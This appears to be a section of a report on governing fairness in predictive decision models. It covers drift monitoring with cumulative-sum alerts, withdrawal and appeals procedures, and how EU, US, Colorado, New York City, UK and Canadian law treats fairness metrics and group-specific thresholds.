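It is reasonable to give affected people the most power at the start, when the question is whether to predict at all. A veto at that stage is easiest to defend if one identifiable group would bear nearly all of the burden. For decisions about metrics and error weights, a panel could have its own technical adviser, see every result, and send a decision back once for a public written answer. An elected official would then decide. In a company, a named executive has to take that role, within whatever limits the law sets.

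### Monitoring after launch

A model that passed every test can drift as applicants change or a vendor updates the software. Risk staff could compare the gap with its limit every month, but a gap that is always slightly too large may never look alarming in any single month. Cumulative-sum monitoring, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses. Narla tested a version for gaps in selection rates with a limit of 0.10 and a margin of 0.01. In its usual form, the calculation at each check is:

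new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + gap − 0.11)

The monitor alerts when the total passes 0.10. A steady gap of 0.14 adds 0.03 at each check and triggers an alert at the fourth. A gap of 0.12 takes 11 checks, or nearly a year if the checks are monthly, and a gap of 0.105 never triggers one. The margin and the alert level therefore determine how much unfairness people experience before anyone investigates, so the person who set the tolerance should approve them too.

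Narla applied the rule to 21 combinations of model and dataset whose thresholds he had adjusted for fairness. He then simulated a drift that took each gap 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor flagged nine combinations within two checks because the adjustment had never brought them under the limit. It took seven or eight checks after the drift began to flag five others, and it never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap peaked near 0.13 but did not stay high long enough. The drift was artificial, so the test shows how the rule behaves but not how often real models drift.

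Small groups cause false alarms here too. Suppose a model selects people from two groups at the same 30% rate, and each monthly check covers 50 people from each group. Chance alone will produce a gap large enough for an immediate alert in about 2% of months, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is more than one in five. Some commercial software instead gives an alert when a period's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. That reduces false alarms but can miss a small, persistent gap. An organisation with few cases could check quarterly, but it would learn of problems later.

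Error rates can't be measured until outcomes are known. A lender that predicts default within 12 months won't know until next January how many of this January's predictions were wrong. In the meantime, it can monitor selection rates, which are available immediately, as well as changes in who applies and how often staff reject the model's recommendations.

### Withdrawing a model

One person should be able to pause a model, but restarting it should require several people to agree. If risk staff need the sponsor's permission to pause it, they may wait weeks while the model keeps making decisions about people. An alert should start an investigation, and a confirmed breach of a blocking limit should end the model's use. A change in the law or in the meaning of the recorded outcome should suspend its use until someone has repeated the tests.

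The decision in step 5 should also include a fallback, because the organisation's old process may be worse than the model, or the staff who ran it may have left. When a vendor owns the model, the contract matters too. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies secure access to change logs, incident reports and independent testing, and that contracts state whether the organisation can drop the system without losing essential data or services. Withdrawing the model doesn't help people it has already harmed, so staff should reopen the decisions it influenced while it was over the limit.

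### Contesting a decision

Even a model that meets every limit will be wrong about some people. Ragnedda and Ruiu say those people need relevant information, a way to challenge the data and how the system classified them, access to a responsible human decision-maker, and a timely remedy. The person who hears the appeal must be able to reverse the decision and should look at the evidence before seeing the model's score.

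Appeals can also reveal errors that routine monitoring misses, but the number of appeals is a poor measure of fairness. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 30 people appeal in the first group but only 10 in the second, perhaps because fewer people in the second group can get legal help. If every appeal succeeds, the model will seem three times as bad for the first group. To learn how often the model wrongly flags people in the second group, an agency has to review a random sample of cases in which nobody appealed.

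## What does the law require?

None of the main discrimination and AI laws in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada requires a predictive model to satisfy equalized odds, predictive parity or calibration. Most require organisations to avoid unjustified discrimination, or to look for it, but leave the choice of metric open. US law, however, forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes, even to close a gap in error rates.

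The position in December 2026 is:

| Law | Names a metric? | Requires an assessment? | Allows use of group data? | Who resolves a conflict between metrics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, by developers and some deployers | Yes, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions | The developer, subject to checks by authorities |
| US employment law | Selection rates, as a rule of thumb | No general duty | For testing, but not for setting cut-off scores | A court, if someone sues |
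| Colorado's 2026 act | No | No | No specific rule | A court, under older discrimination law |
| New York City's hiring law | Selection-rate ratios | Yearly independent audit | Yes, the audit depends on it | Nobody, because the audit uses one metric |
| UK equality duty | No | Public bodies must consider the effect on equality | Yes, for equality monitoring | The public body, subject to review by a court |
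| Canada's directive | No | Yes, before launch | Within privacy law | Officials, at a level that depends on the stakes |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats most models used in hiring, education, credit scoring, welfare and criminal justice as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the act's word for the developer. Under Article 9, the provider has to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to test the model against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand. Article 10 requires it to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The provider has to choose the metrics and thresholds itself, because the act does not specify them.

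The technical documentation is the closest thing in the act to the decision record described earlier. It must cover what the model is designed to optimise, the trade-offs the provider made to comply, how accurate the model is for particular groups, and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. It must also include signed and dated test reports. A provider that equalised false positive rates and let predictive values diverge should probably explain that choice here. The documentation is for regulators, and the people the model assesses have no general right to see it.

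Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk model. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, but not most private employers. The deployer describes how it will use the model, which groups the model could affect, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It can do this without calculating error rates. It then notifies the regulator of the results.

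*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the act in July, lets deployers reuse relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment. It also postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the deadline for stand-alone models, such as those used in hiring or education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

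Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for models intended for public authorities. The original act applied that date to models already in use before the main deadline, so an agency that launches a new model in 2028 may not be able to rely on it.

Until then, older discrimination law still applies. It prohibits a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. It sets no numerical limit. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes how equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory. In France, Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time. Its owner, Meta, replied that the system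 finds the people most likely to be interested. An accurate prediction of interest would explain the gap, but Meta would still have to justify it.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

European data protection law restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so auditors can use them more easily.

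The original AI Act let providers of high-risk models process special categories to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other kinds of AI. The organisation has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
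- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The processing must also be strictly necessary. The European Commission had proposed a looser standard, but Parliament and the member states restored the strict one. EU data protection bodies had asked for a similar limit, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

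Two of the conditions could make good testing harder. If no other party is allowed access, an independent tester may have to work inside the organisation's own systems, and lawyers could still disagree about whether the tester counts as another party. The deletion rule hinders monitoring, because an organisation that deletes its ethnicity data after fixing a gap can't tell whether the gap has come back.

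The article permits but does not require this testing for deployers and for models that aren't high-risk. An organisation that wants to avoid finding a gap can therefore choose not to collect the data, although it may still be liable for discrimination.

### Who decides what is fair in Europe?

The details of Article 10 will come largely from a technical standard, prEN 18283, which the European standards bodies opened for public comment in October 2026. Such standards are voluntary, but once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the act that the standard covers.

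Napolitano reports that the draft acknowledges that fairness metrics can't all be optimised at once. It requires the provider to:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race, religion, disability and age.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify it.
3. Set tolerances before testing.
4. Record all of this in a bias profile, which becomes part of the technical documentation.

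Under the tests, the model counts as unacceptable until the provider shows otherwise. The provider must test the data and the model's output, but testing real outcomes is only recommended. A provider could therefore comply without learning that caseworkers follow the model's flags for one group and ignore them for another.

Napolitano's main criticism is that companies still choose what counts as fair. People affected by a model have no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose, what biases it found, or how large a gap it accepts. Most providers of high-risk models also assess their own compliance, without an outside audit. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's summary of the draft, supports the criticism. It defines the draft's subject as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification. According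 to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, a companion draft on risk management also has providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

The standard need not prescribe one metric for everyone. The right metric depends on the use, and a standards committee has little authority to choose one for a whole continent. *Standardised bias?* reports the view that such committees lack the legitimacy to settle moral questions alone and may be unable to get groups with opposing interests to agree. Publishing the bias profiles would answer much of Napolitano's criticism without requiring agreement on a metric.

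### The four-fifths rule

US employment law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required diplomas and test scores unrelated to most of what the jobs involved. Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

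A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The four-fifths rule applies at the first step. It comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. An employer below that threshold can still win at the second step, and the gap may not count as adverse impact if it is based on very few people. An employer above the threshold can still lose, because a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant.

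Suppose an employer hires 10 of 20 male applicants and 7 of 20 female applicants. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.7, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about four times in ten. If a larger employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. The first employer fails the four-fifths rule and the second passes, even though the evidence of a real difference is far stronger for the second.

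In this area of law, a plaintiff starts a case by showing a departure from demographic parity, and the employer can defeat it with evidence that the test predicts job performance. The 1978 guidelines also contain a definition of unfairness that resembles calibration, under which a test may be unfair if one group typically scores lower but doesn't perform correspondingly worse in the job. Neither the statute nor the four-fifths rule mentions false positive or false negative rates.

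### The less discriminatory alternative

The third step matters more for predictive models than for most older tests, because developers can search among many models for one with smaller gaps. For example, Alcarva's debiased lending model was both more accurate and closer to parity than the simple logistic regression. Where disparate-impact law applies, a company that kept using the simple model would struggle to justify that choice.

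However, the person suing has to prove that such an alternative exists, and a rejected applicant rarely has the data to train one. The 1978 guidelines expect employers to look for alternatives themselves when they validate a test. Courts have given little guidance on how much accuracy an employer must give up to adopt an alternative. A decision record that lists the rejected models will help an organisation answer this question, though keeping one carries legal risk.

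### Can thresholds differ by group?

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits US employers from adjusting scores on hiring tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Federal lending rules generally prohibit lenders from considering race or sex when they assess creditworthiness. The Constitution also requires any use of race by US government bodies to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A court that set different detention thresholds for Black and white defendants would almost certainly violate this requirement.

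An organisation can therefore face liability for both a disparity and the most direct way of removing it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered New Haven's decision to discard the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court ruled that discarding them was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose a disparate-impact case if it used the results.

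The Court added that, before anyone takes a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to all races. This suggests that comparing several models before launch is legally safer than changing the results after seeing who passed. Reweighting and fairness constraints fall between these cases, because they use group membership in training but may not need it when the model makes decisions. No Supreme Court decision settles whether choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is disparate treatment.

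Some uses of group membership are lawful. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score that took the defendant's sex into account. The court reasoned that including sex made the prediction more accurate because men and women reoffend at different rates. The defendant had claimed a denial of due process, so the court did not decide whether using sex this way violates equal protection.

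European law is less absolute but still restrictive. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that left room to consider each candidate individually. A lower threshold that software applies to everyone in a group looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*. Article 4a may not help either, because it permits the use of sensitive data to correct bias but requires that the data be deleted, and a group threshold can't be applied without knowing each new applicant's group for as long as the system is in use.

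The law often treats disability differently from race. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, treating a disabled person more favorably because of their disability isn't discrimination against people who are not disabled. The fictional benefits agency in the specimen record set a higher threshold for reviewing disabled claimants. In Britain, it would therefore have had a much stronger legal position than if it had set separate thresholds by race.

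### US federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July. By the end of September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. It has since proposed to rescind the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule.

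The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding.

An executive order can't repeal a statute. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the 1991 act, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, also allows them. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged, among other things, that it had failed to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. A company that stops testing because federal agencies have pulled back on enforcement is taking a considerable risk, particularly since a later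 administration could resume it.

The federal government has also begun to argue that some laws against disparate impact are unlawful. In April, the Justice Department (2026) joined a lawsuit against Colorado, claiming that requiring AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It argued that companies facing liability will adjust their models until the disparities disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*). No court has ruled on this argument in the case.

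The pressure is real, but the argument depends on the assumption that removing every disparity is the only safe response. Under traditional disparate-impact law, an organisation may keep a disparity that it can justify. If courts accepted the argument in full, it could threaten that body of law as well as newer AI laws.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk notes that it omits the duty of care, impact assessments and risk-management programs.

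The new act is mainly about information and appeals. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or public benefits. Developers must describe the intended uses, the kinds of training data, known limitations, and how to monitor the system. They don't have to report error rates for any group unless those rates count as known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use such technology. After an adverse decision, deployers have 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it.

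The affected person can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected, but not a prediction or score, and can ask for a human to review the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act defines meaningful review as requiring a reviewer who has the authority and training to change the decision, considers the primary evidence, and does not simply default to the system's output.

The act has large gaps for the uses discussed here. Its list of covered decisions does not include bail or sentencing. It also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, so a model like Amsterdam's might fall outside it.

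The act relies on existing state law for discrimination itself. If someone proves unlawful discrimination, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended or agreed. Contracts generally can't shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other, and complying with the act is no defence. These rules give a deployer good reason to ask a vendor for results by group, even though the act doesn't require the vendor to provide them.

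The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The state published draft rules in August and an interim draft on 6 October, but had not issued final rules by the time it held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have almost no time to comply, and asked for at least 12 months. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations wanted stronger rules.

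Enforcement may start much later than January because of the lawsuit that the AI company xAI brought against the 2024 act. A court order of 27 April, which covers both the act and its replacement, bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request, so if the state adopted them on 31 December, xAI could wait until 28 January, and the ruling would come later still. The order doesn't prevent people from suing under older discrimination law.

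The new act removed the duty that was the main target of the federal complaint, so xAI may have to change its case. But federal opposition has continued. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal against state AI laws named the act Colorado had already repealed.

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only when a business uses a model's output without meaningful human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A bank whose staff properly review every score could therefore fall outside California's rules but still be covered by Colorado's. California generally requires businesses to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt if they work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate, but the business has to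 decide how to show that.

### What New York City measures

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual because it prescribes a calculation. The yearly audit of an automated hiring tool must report selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

If the tool produces scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then compares those shares. The median may be far from the threshold the employer uses. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower:

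| | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
| In the top 10% | 122 | 78 | 0.64 |

An employer that interviews only the top 10% could publish a ratio of 0.82 while selecting people at a ratio of 0.64.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue. The audit leaves out error rates and predictive values, and it doesn't cover age or disability. Auditors may also exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable ratios but may leave the smallest groups with no information.

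Fines can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. However, the state audit described earlier showed that the city has rarely found violations.

### The UK and Canada

When making policy, British public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity under the Equality Act 2010. A court examines whether the body seriously considered these aims, but doesn't choose a fairness metric for it.

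The public sector equality duty can stop a project. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, although nobody had proved that it was. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. A public body that buys a model therefore needs either enough access to test it or enough evidence from someone who has tested it.

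Canada requires more scrutiny when the stakes are higher. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching a system. The assessment is a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected, and the answers place the system on one of four impact levels. Departments must test for unintended bias and publish the results of the assessment. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

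Higher-stakes systems also need more senior approval. Under the original directive, a level-three system needed approval from the department's most senior official, and a level-four system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The level depends on the questionnaire, not on the size of any measured gap, so two models for the same decision could reach the same level even if only one had unequal error rates. The official who approves the system therefore has to ask for those rates.
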